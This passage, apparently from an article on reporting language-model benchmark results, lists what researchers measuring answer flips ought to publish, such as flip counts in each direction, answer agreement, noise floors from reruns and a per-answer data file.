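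- The number of flips in each direction. A reader can't run McNemar's test on a flip rate of 15% alone, but can on 80 losses and 70 gains.
- Answer agreement, since the flip rate leaves out the 50 questions on which the model gave two different wrong answers.
- The noise floor, from reruns of the identical input with the same settings. Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta and colleagues' use of flips partly because many flips occur even when nobody has changed the model.
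- The number of variants per question, how the researchers made and checked them, and which comparison produced each figure.
- The number of answers per question and variant, and how the researchers combined them.

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per answer, giving the question, the variant, the run, the answer and its mark. Readers can calculate all these measures from it, including ones the researchers left out. Singh estimates that such a file takes only a few megabytes for a benchmark of a few thousand questions.
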